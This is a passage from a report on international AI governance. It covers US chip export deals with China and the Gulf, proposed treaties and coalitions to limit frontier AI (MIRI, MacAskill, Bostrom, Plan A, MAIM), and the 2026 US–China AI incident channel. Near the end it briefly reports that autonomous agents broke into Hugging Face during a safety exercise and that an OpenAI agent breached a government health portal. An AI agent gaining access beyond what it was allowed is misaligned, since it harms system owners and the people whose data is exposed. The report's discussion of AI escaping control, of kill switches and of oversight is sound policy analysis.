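The United States was meanwhile selling chips to China, the country all these conditions were meant to exclude. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best, to approved customers in China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made this official by agreeing to review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them.

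A seller's shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what it ships to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). China could therefore receive at most a third of the two countries' combined supply of that chip. This preserves an American advantage in each chip but sets no absolute ceiling, since the Chinese allowance grows with American sales. Sellers must also show that American customers have enough supply, Chinese buyers must screen their own users, and military and intelligence uses remain prohibited.

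The US government also takes a share. According to Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026), each product must be independently tested in the United States before export, and Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff on advanced chips that enter the country for customers elsewhere. The chips are mostly made in Taiwan, so they have to enter the United States for testing, which makes them subject to the tariff.

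Nvidia is selling to Chinese companies, but Beijing is not bidding against anyone. If anything, it has been reluctant to let them buy, because it wants them to use Chinese chips. The conditions on the sales are looser than the near-ban they replaced. Supporters of the policy can argue that open, limited sales are easier to supervise than smuggling, and that they slow Huawei's growth by taking some of its customers. The sales still weaken Washington's case to others, because a Malaysian data centre now has to turn away Chinese customers above a threshold, while an American company can apply to sell chips directly to some of the same customers.

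### The rival offers

The United States and China also have programmes for countries that want AI and cannot build it alone. The American AI Exports Program, which Trump created in July 2025, offers complete packages of American technology on terms set out in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). In the same week, China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi Jinping promoted the organisation again at a summit of Pacific countries that autumn.

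| Offer | What a partner receives | What it accepts | Joint limits on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Chips, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications in one package | American suppliers and US export controls | None |
| Pax Silica | A place in a supply chain for chips and AI among US partners | Cooperation on protecting that supply chain | None |
| China's action plan and proposed organisation | Help with infrastructure and training, and a seat in a new international body | No duty to drop American suppliers | None that bind members |
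| Chinese open-weight models | Models to download, adapt and run | The terms of the model's licence | None |

China's free models are difficult to outbid, because a government can take them without signing anything or admitting an inspector. Lehane complained in his submission that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed American investors that January, was "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that customers would lose their privacy and security by using it. Competition from free models could push American exporters to relax their own conditions.

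Giving a model away brings China less lasting influence than leasing it would. The recipient also needs chips to run the model, and the best chips are still American. This is why Huawei comes up in almost every American deal. If Huawei could export large numbers of competitive chips, a country could get both the model and the hardware without accepting American terms.

### Does selling build a coalition?

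Officials in the Biden and Trump administrations have defended exports as a way to build a coalition. The Biden White House wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails", and Jeffery Kessler, who announced the end of Biden's framework, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" with trusted countries, as Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports. The reasoning is that a customer that builds on American chips would need the next generation too, so it would keep following the supplier's security rules. Those rules would become a common standard as more countries joined. If the United States refused to sell, Huawei would supply the same countries with fewer conditions.

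Critics reply that Washington is trading away its leverage. American officials had restricted chips to the Gulf because China might get hold of them there, and a five-gigawatt campus would make any leak much larger. A customer that already has its chips also has less to fear from a cutoff than one still waiting for them. Other governments, meanwhile, learn from individual deals to hold out for better terms. The UAE went from strict licensing to a promise of 500,000 chips a year and then to a better legal status, and any country in a similar position can ask for as much.

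So far the evidence favours the defenders on one point, because the United States kept its leverage over the UAE after the 2025 deal. In late 2026 it was still deciding which Emirati companies could receive chips. AI hardware ages quickly, so customers come back for newer chips, and G42 has already given up its Chinese partners. This leverage depends on American chips remaining better than Huawei's.

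The critics are right that Washington has used most of its leverage for purposes other than safety, obtaining investment, a tariff and the exclusion of Chinese suppliers. Hardly any of the known terms limit how powerful a model a customer may train or require anyone to test it first. The main exceptions are the responsible-AI terms between Microsoft and G42 and OpenAI's own reviews, both of which depend largely on the companies.

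The partners also have little influence over the rules they follow. Singapore and Israel joined Pax Silica in December 2025. Eleven months later, the United States imposed its new licence requirement on chips going to Singapore, and Israeli chip designers found they could not qualify for the "authorised" status open to designers in Taiwan and other favoured countries.

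## 2025 and 2026: coalition designs that try to prevent defection

Few of the bargains over chips limited how powerful a system anyone could build. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers designed arrangements that would set such limits or find other ways to share control. They paid more attention than most earlier writers to members that cheat. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute wanted the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggested a joint project led by the United States. Nick Bostrom proposed letting foreigners buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues proposed that the United States and China slow down together.

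### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, expects superintelligence built with today's methods to escape human control. Aaron Scher and three colleagues there wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. They want the halt to cover every country because they think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months if only the United States paused, and another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if only the United States and China did.

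The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations a developer uses.

| Activity | Size | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10^22 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Smaller training runs | Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
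| Linking AI chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

MAGIC, the 2023 plan for a single world developer, used the same top limit, but this proposal would let nobody exceed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so companies could keep using it but could not train another model with that many operations. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two years at full speed to perform 10^24 operations, so a forbidden training run on an unmonitored cluster would be very slow.

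Members would set these limits jointly and enforce them at home. The United States and China would be the first members of the executive council, and each could veto any change. A technical body would track chips and check how data centres use them. In an emergency, its director could change a limit at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

The council would also approve challenge inspections, which a member requests when it suspects a violation. Because the council acts by consensus, either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites, much as the Soviet Union could have blocked its own punishment in 1946. The draft leaves both countries free to keep spying on each other, which would partly make up for blocked inspections.

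Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but its disputed status would complicate signing a treaty that China helps to lead. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan take the same position on this treaty as it does on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan does not belong to the NPT but considers itself bound by it, and lets IAEA inspectors into its nuclear sites under an agreement that includes the United States.

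A fixed limit on computing power would become less effective as algorithms improved, a problem Ho and colleagues also saw in 2023. The draft therefore bans some research too, and allows only approved methods in monitored training. Officials would interview researchers and encourage whistleblowers. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so this may be practical, though intrusive.

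Nobody could legally build a superintelligence to sell, so any bidding would be for chips and expertise. Members would withhold AI chips and chip-making equipment from outsiders. A country that tried to build superintelligence would face diplomatic pressure, then sanctions, and possibly action to disrupt its project. These threats would put heavy pressure on a small country but much less on the United States or China, because the main penalty for either would be the other's return to racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, the threat to resume racing works only if cheating is detected soon enough.

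### How Intelsat shared a satellite network

In Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), MacAskill, a philosopher, and Hadshar examine a precedent from commercial technology, Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites.

In the early 1960s the United States was behind the Soviet Union in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a success that would impress developing countries. It also wanted to stop AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, from building a private network that would serve mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress created a company, COMSAT, to work with other countries on a global system. Two years later the United States, a group of European states, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat. Members invested in the system and paid to use it, and they received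 satellite service, a return on their investment and free access to the technical information.

Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent. New members would dilute everyone's share, but the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, so at least some Europeans had to agree. If members still disagreed after 60 days on certain matters, such as the budget or a launch, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it permanently.

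European governments accepted these terms because they could not build a rival system and the United States promised to renegotiate. Under the permanent agreements of 1973, COMSAT began to hand over management, and a new rule capped the American vote at 40 per cent. By then Intelsat covered every continent. The Soviet Union started a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small. National and regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later took much of Intelsat's business, and it became a private company in 2001.

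Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant power will share some control when it wants other countries' consent, but much weaker evidence about defection. A country that launched its own satellites cost Intelsat some revenue, whereas a member that took AGI research home might gain a decisive advantage over the others. Armed forces also had separate satellites for secret communications, but the same AGI could serve a business or an army. In a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, a reader also doubted that a multilateral project could keep its technology from spreading.

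The United States could have built the satellites alone, but its AI companies depend on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chip-making machines. MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that this dependence makes an agreement more attractive to Washington, though perhaps slower to negotiate. They leave enforcement for later work.

### MacAskill's treaty

MacAskill sketches a treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note, and expects many of the treaty's details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are home to essential parts of the chip industry. China could join later with fewer rights. Taiwan would not be a founder, which might make China more willing to join.

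The founders would own a single project and hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, to build AGI for it. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model using more than 10^27 operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MIRI's. The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Countries that follow the rules would receive 10 per cent. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote.

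With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could settle ordinary questions alone, but deploying a model, releasing its weights or enforcing the treaty would take two-thirds. MacAskill's summary also requires the consent of two-thirds of the founders for these decisions, although his draft treaty text leaves this out. If the founders' consent were required, any four of the nine could stop the project from handing a model's weights to an outsider. The United States could also block any vote to punish itself, since the other owners together would fall short of two-thirds.

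MacAskill therefore adds technical safeguards in case the United States defects, for example by seizing the data centres once AGI exists. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill does not specify whether one government could shut everything down by itself. That power would protect a small ally, but any ally could also use it to demand concessions by threatening a shutdown.

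Countries outside the project would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI against their sovereignty. To qualify, they would have to avoid unauthorised frontier training and not attack members. Countries that did not qualify would lose all AI-related trade with members. A government that trusted these promises would pay a private seller much less for protection, but it would have to trust a project that the United States mostly controls.

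### What middle powers could withhold

In MacAskill's plan, a small group of democracies would form a coalition before negotiating with Washington. They would be middle powers, countries with economic or military weight that cannot match the leading powers in AI on their own. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc over Intelsat for the same reason.

Their best leverage is in the chip industry. They could threaten to withhold essential equipment, such as the Dutch machines that print the most advanced chips, or to supply China instead. They could also close their markets to American AI products or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. MacAskill also considers an "Airbus for AGI", a joint AI developer of their own, which could threaten to cut corners on safety or sell its models' weights to China.

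If the middle powers threatened to supply China, they would be making two great powers bid for their equipment in order to create a coalition that would then forbid such sales. Carrying out the threat would speed up a Chinese project that might be as dangerous to them as the American one. Withholding equipment from the United States would be safer, but it would work only before American companies had enough chips to build AGI.

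MacAskill admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but he expects governments to take greater risks if they believe AGI is near and fear being left powerless. He also thinks the threats do not need to be very credible, because the United States would give up so little by agreeing. Asking for so little makes a deal easier to reach, but it also means the allies would use their best leverage to obtain limited control.

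### Shares instead of a treaty

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes a model that builds on existing companies and property laws. In its main example, an American company developing AGI sells shares to people and governments around the world, including America's rivals. Any one country might hold up to about 20 per cent.

The company's shares could carry different voting rights. In Bostrom's illustration, a class A share has one vote, a class B share has ten and a class C share has a thousand. The company might sell class B and C shares only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI.

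The investors would share the company's profits and some influence over it. Their governments would not have to stop their own projects or admit inspectors, though Bostrom would welcome further arms control agreements. As in his 2014 book, he expects a share of the profits to make racing somewhat less urgent. Wealthy investors in many countries, including the United States, would also have a reason to oppose an American attempt to confiscate the company.

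For more protection, the company could put data centres in several countries and let foreign governments jointly shut them down. Each government would regularly send a coded signal, and the computers would run only if a minimum number of signals arrived. With nine governments and a minimum of four signals, six governments would have to withhold theirs to stop the computers, so no single government could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown.

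The model does little to prevent bidding, because the company would choose its customers and prices within limits set by the host government. Bostrom also considers a version with several AGI companies, and acknowledges that if one gave up a harmful but profitable product, another might supply it. Foreign shareholders might oppose an exclusive sale to a rival, and they would recover some of what they paid the company through dividends. In the earlier auction example, three states each paid a seller 30 to keep a system from their rivals. A state that owned a fifth of the seller would receive 18 of that 90, but dividends would not restore its security if a rival got the system.

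Under this model, existing shareholders in AI companies would also gain if new investors bid up the price, while people in poor countries could afford very few shares. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but points out that an American national project would exclude the 95.8 per cent of humanity who live outside the United States. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. He estimates about 0.90 to 0.92 for global share ownership and 0.96 for a project that all Americans own equally. The difference is modest, and the estimate for share ownership is rough. MacAskill's plan would at least reserve some equity for countries that could not afford to buy any.

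The host government would still control the most important decisions. It could ban a product, restrict exports or halt development, and Bostrom expects that China might continue its own projects for this reason. He replies that rivals would have even more reason to do so if the United States nationalised AGI or a few private investors owned it. This fairly defends open investment against those two alternatives, but it gives a rival little assurance that the United States will hold back.

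### Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan calls for a deal among all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

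Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it would work in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would send auditors into chip companies and factories to see where new chips went. They would find existing chips by looking for very large data centres and checking sales records, and the group estimates that they could locate 98.5 per cent of them. The owners would then have to move the chips to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to develop.

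Kokotajlo's plan would let companies keep training better models, which MIRI's treaty would prohibit. The two governments would set a ceiling on capabilities and raise it together. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matched the most brilliant people, and have those systems work under close supervision on making superintelligence safe. Other countries would get data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but little say in the rules. Kokotajlo still expects rapid growth during the slowdown, with economic output perhaps doubling every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

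Plan A assumes that each government will cheat if it can. Its main safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", which Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips would work only while China kept sending coded permission. If China caught the United States breaking the deal, it could withhold that permission. The United States would presumably have a similar hold over Chinese chips. A defector would quickly lose the means to race, which is a much stronger penalty than seeing its rival start racing again.

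A country might still hide some chips. The group calculates that a secret project with the missing 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* estimates that such a project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. These are the group's own estimates, and nobody can test them without knowing how future AI will improve.

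Plan A would also remove much of the reason to bid, because everyone in the world could use the permitted models and companies would have to be open about "everything but the model weights", as Kokotajlo told Axios. OpenAI's founders had similar hopes for openness in 2015 but proposed no joint limits on hardware.

If the deal collapsed, however, the world would have far more chips than it has today, and a government or company could use them to improve AI very quickly. Forethought calls this the "dry tinder" problem. Someone who already considers human extinction 99 per cent likely would think this adds little risk, but for someone who puts the likelihood at 10 per cent and expects a chip shortage to slow progress, a failed deal could be much worse than no deal. Plan A relies on mutual compute destruction to prevent this. One contributor to the scenario prefers a version that restricts chip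 supply and lets algorithms improve, which he thinks might gain 15 to 30 years.

Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A explains how the two countries would watch each other but not how they would make decisions. If China wanted to raise the ceiling and the United States refused, neither would have a procedure to follow. Under MIRI's draft, by contrast, the old limit stands if the council cannot agree. One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that he would welcome a better structure, and that transparency and mutual compute destruction would be an improvement even if governments had to settle everything else case by case. That may be true at first, but the scenario depends on the two governments repeatedly agreeing on how fast to go.

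### Deterrence without a coalition

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described an alternative that needs no agreement, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that made an aggressive bid to dominate AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly degrade a training run or, at the extreme, attack the data centres. The three argued that the leading AI powers were already in this position. States would pool nothing and would rely on their own spies to find dangerous projects.

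Sabotage could make building alone less attractive. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a state got 12 by building alone and 10 if both sides held back. If sabotage succeeded more than one time in six and left the builder with nothing, building alone would be worth less than 10 on average, so a state that expected its rival to hold back would do the same. A state that expected its rival to build would still build. The calculation ignores retaliation, and a strike on a data centre could start a war.

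Deterrence is poorly suited to preventing a sale. Rivals can watch a large data centre being built over many months, but a company could send a finished model abroad in hours, and the buyer might run it in several places. States might also disagree about which projects were aggressive. MIRI's treaty also allows members to disrupt a violator's project, but they would first have agreed on what counts as a violation. Under Plan A, each government would go further and accept in advance that the other could disable its chips.

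### Verification and secrecy

Each of the two US–China deals depends on inspections that hostile governments would trust. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, considers such inspections feasible for large data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in weapons and other mobile devices, which face severe political obstacles. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has recommended that the US government and industry develop verification technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. IFP also wants the United States to extend its lead in AI, so supporters of this technology do not necessarily want a joint slowdown.

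Some critics think it unnecessary to search for existing chips, because new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on how many chips escape monitoring, not on their share of the world's total. They also doubt that voluntary declarations would be enough, because China and the United States would each assume the other was hiding chips.

The two groups disagree most about secrecy. MIRI would restrict research that leads towards superintelligence, while Plan A would make nearly all AI research public. One reason for openness, given in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, is that "we could learn what's scary and stop doing that". Publication would also leave fewer commercial secrets for inspectors to expose, although it would not protect military ones.

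In the discussion of Plan A, one reader argued that researchers who published freely would probably find a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on large data centres useless. The reader wanted security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. One author replied that such rules would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but he was willing to consider them if political support appeared. He also said that a longer halt, which the scenario calls Plan S, might be even better than Plan A.

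Another participant argued that if only American and Chinese officials learned of a very efficient algorithm, each government could use it without the other's knowledge. Research limits can delay that discovery, but once it happened, the deal would depend on both governments being too afraid of the technology to use it.

### Domestic politics

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A gives an American president powers that no president has. Private companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and the courts would hear challenges from the owners. He also thinks Plan A does not account for the danger that AI would further concentrate power in the Chinese Communist Party, even if the United States kept its technological lead.

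Alexander answers that the scenario deliberately assumes wise American leaders but requires other governments to act believably. He thinks China might accept because it shares some American fears and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position. In the comments on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of the authors concedes that this argument would weaken if China caught up, but adds that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal. Alexander also expects that a crisis could make drastic measures acceptable, and wants a detailed plan to be ready. Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept their treaty. They propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and adding restrictions as political support grows.

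Governments could also misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their reply is much less persuasive to someone who thinks superintelligence is far away, since governments would gain the new powers over researchers immediately.

Any deal would also have to survive changes of government. Alexander notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down in 2023 and expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two, while MIRI's treaty might have to last much longer. China could switch off the chips in the Mongolian data centres, which would make it hard for a later president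 to abandon Plan A but might also keep Congress from ever approving it.

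## 2026: company proposals for a global body and talks between Washington and Beijing

In 2026 OpenAI again proposed a global body for AI, and the American and Chinese governments began talks about AI's risks. OpenAI's leaders wanted the body to have some authority over AI laboratories. The two governments agreed only to exchange views and to set up a channel for dangerous incidents.

### OpenAI's proposals in May and July

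On 13 May, hours before Trump began a summit with Xi in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a US-led global body that included China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg story, reports that he compared it to the IAEA, which China belongs to. He suggested building it by linking the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, with other countries' AI safety institutes.

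In March 2025 Lehane had proposed a compact of American allies and partners that would compete with China's network. He now wanted to include China, though he said only that it might "potentially participate". The safety institutes would be a modest start, because their experts could agree on how to test a model but the institutes have no power to inspect a foreign company or stop it from selling one.

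American companies, including OpenAI, were complaining at the time that Chinese developers used the outputs of American models to build cheaper rivals with fewer safeguards. A body that gave Chinese developers more access to those models would make such copying easier, unless the body had rules against it.

The White House was another obstacle, because its officials had already indicated that they would reject worldwide governance of AI. OpenAI also wanted Washington to require government tests of the most advanced models, while the administration was preparing an executive order that emphasised voluntary review. A US-led body with compulsory tests would therefore have asked other countries to accept tests that the United States did not require of its own companies.

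Altman set out his version in the Financial Times on 1 July, soon after the heads of leading AI laboratories had discussed common standards with world leaders at a G7 summit in France. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he proposed a forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, provide impartial analysis of the capabilities and risks of AI systems, and make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman wrote that it could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing".

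He named three models: aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA. The IAEA sends in its own inspectors, while the aviation system audits national regulators. International committees of financial regulators write standards that bind banks only after each country adopts them. Under the financial model, the United States and China could ignore any AI standard they disliked. The nuclear model would require both to admit foreign inspectors. Amodei has argued for rules closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which SiliconANGLE describes as more prescriptive than Altman's forum.

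SiliconANGLE considers enforcement the open question, because developers train their models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. Even if inspections become feasible within a few years, as Harack thinks they could, the data centres' owners and their governments would still have to agree to let inspectors in.

Altman's wording implies only one penalty, the loss of access. That would matter to a country with no advanced AI of its own, but much less to China, which has capable models, and not at all to an American laboratory, which supplies the technology. The forum would have to rely on the laboratories' home governments to govern the laboratories.

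Guaranteed access would weaken laboratories' bargaining position, as it would under Ho and colleagues' Collaborative, but only if all members got the same models at the same time. Otherwise, governments could still bid for a better model, or for the same model six months earlier.

Meanwhile, the US government was showing how much control it already had over American AI companies. In June a Commerce Department order restricting foreign access forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by the start of July the company had restored only Fable 5. OpenAI agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners that the government approved. Because these cases concern finished models, they are better evidence than the chip rules that a government can limit whom its own laboratories sell to. They also gave other governments a reason to want either a forum that guaranteed their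 access or a supplier outside the United States.

### Whose interests would the rules serve?

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) presents a single American standard as the foundation for a US-led global framework, and warns that a "patchwork" of state laws would slow American companies down. He wants state laws to stick to a few essentials and leave national security risks to federal experts. His argument gives some support to the suspicion that a company backs a global body because the body is a long way off, and the company can use the idea in the meantime to argue against stricter laws at home. In 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to protect it from state AI laws.

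Lehane's post, published two weeks after Altman's article, also describes the global framework as "democratic" and does not mention China. It isn't clear how China could join a framework with that purpose. The change in emphasis since May may reflect different audiences, since Lehane made his May remarks on the eve of the Beijing summit and wrote in July about American law, but it makes the offer to China look less firm.

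The reply is that the essentials Lehane lists would burden OpenAI, because developers would have to publish their risk assessments, report serious safety incidents and submit to independent audits. He also supports strong security standards and protection for whistleblowers. Federal testing has a reasonable safety case too, because federal agencies have access to classified information and technical staff that a state government would struggle to match. Lehane writes that democratic governments should make the critical decisions, "not solely" the laboratories.

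These points rebut the charge that OpenAI wants no rules, but they don't show whether it wants rules that its competitors would find harder to meet, or whether it would accept a decision that lost it an important sale. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts writing for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed that the G7 accept the industry's offer to help set standards only if the resulting agreement is enforceable. That condition is sensible because a company with selfish motives can still help write a good rule, if somebody else can enforce it.

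### Amodei's essay and the Security Council

On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI reported that he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

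The companies could admit evaluators without waiting for a government or for each other. Evaluators inside a laboratory would learn far more about how it works than outsiders can, and a treaty might later use their findings. But promising to admit evaluators would not commit a company to slowing down, and Beijing would have little reason to trust people whom an American company had let in on its own terms.

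On 23 September Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on AI's risks. Nine years earlier, according to The Wall Street Journal, Brockman had named the Council's nuclear powers as possible customers for AGI.

### The agreement of September and its two texts

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first AI dialogue between their governments since Trump's return to office, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. (Officials under Biden had held talks on AI with China in Geneva in 2024.) The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). During the visit, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*).

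Each government then published its own account of what the two had agreed. The American wording below comes from Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which reprints the White House's list, and the Chinese wording comes from the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

| | American text | Chinese text |
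|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No mention of this |

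The two accounts match on all points of substance but differ on the name. The White House says both leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry's account uses "AI" throughout. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including today's systems. The White House's wording therefore doesn't mean that the two governments have agreed to treat systems beyond human ability as a separate category, as the draft treaties on superintelligence do.

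The accounts differ more on arms. In the American text, Trump called for three-way arms control negotiations with Russia and China, which the Chinese text leaves out. The Chinese text adds that the American and Chinese armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. Neither text limits what anyone may build, sell or deploy, or provides for inspections.

American officials wanted the talks to stay narrow. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control", Stan reports. The United States had also asked the G20 not to govern AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasts the talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The two positions are compatible as long as the talks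 produce no rules, which is a good reason to expect the talks to stay narrow.

### What would count as an incident

Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) adds that nobody has explained what kind of notice each side would give. An investor quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP article in The Straits Times, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side.

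Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American public broadcaster, that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country would be a likely trigger for a notice. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

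If an American company's AI agents accidentally got into the control system of a Chinese power station, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from the United States and might respond before learning that nobody had ordered it. A quick call could help, but only if the caller knew what had happened. Triolo therefore thinks each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold, and probably assign technical staff to the work. Lehane also lists incident reporting as essential, so domestic law on it would directly help an international arrangement.

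The threshold could be high or low. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thinks both leaders should quickly hear of any incident affecting nuclear command systems. Deliberate attacks would be much harder to handle, because a government that had ordered one would be very unlikely to report it, or could use the channel to pass it off as an accident.

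Most of these analysts think notification is about as far as the talks can go for now. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chan told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made it easier for him to approve the talks, which suggests that talks might become harder if China caught up.

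Incident notices would not assure either government that its rival was holding back, because neither has promised to. They might still change how the two governments see the danger, and in Roussel and colleagues' model that change turns a race into a game of trust. McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks. But a detailed report of what an agent did also reveals what the country's best systems can do, which could intensify a close race, judging by Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. Triolo warns that the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information, but the information most useful for safety may often be the most sensitive.

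### Shenzhen and the November exchange

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing practices would go further than incident notices because they concern models that haven't yet done any harm, but they would not commit either government to block a model that failed a test.

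Six days later the Commerce Department issued its new rule on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump and Xi still met amicably in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, they pledged more cooperation on AI. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times adds in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control.

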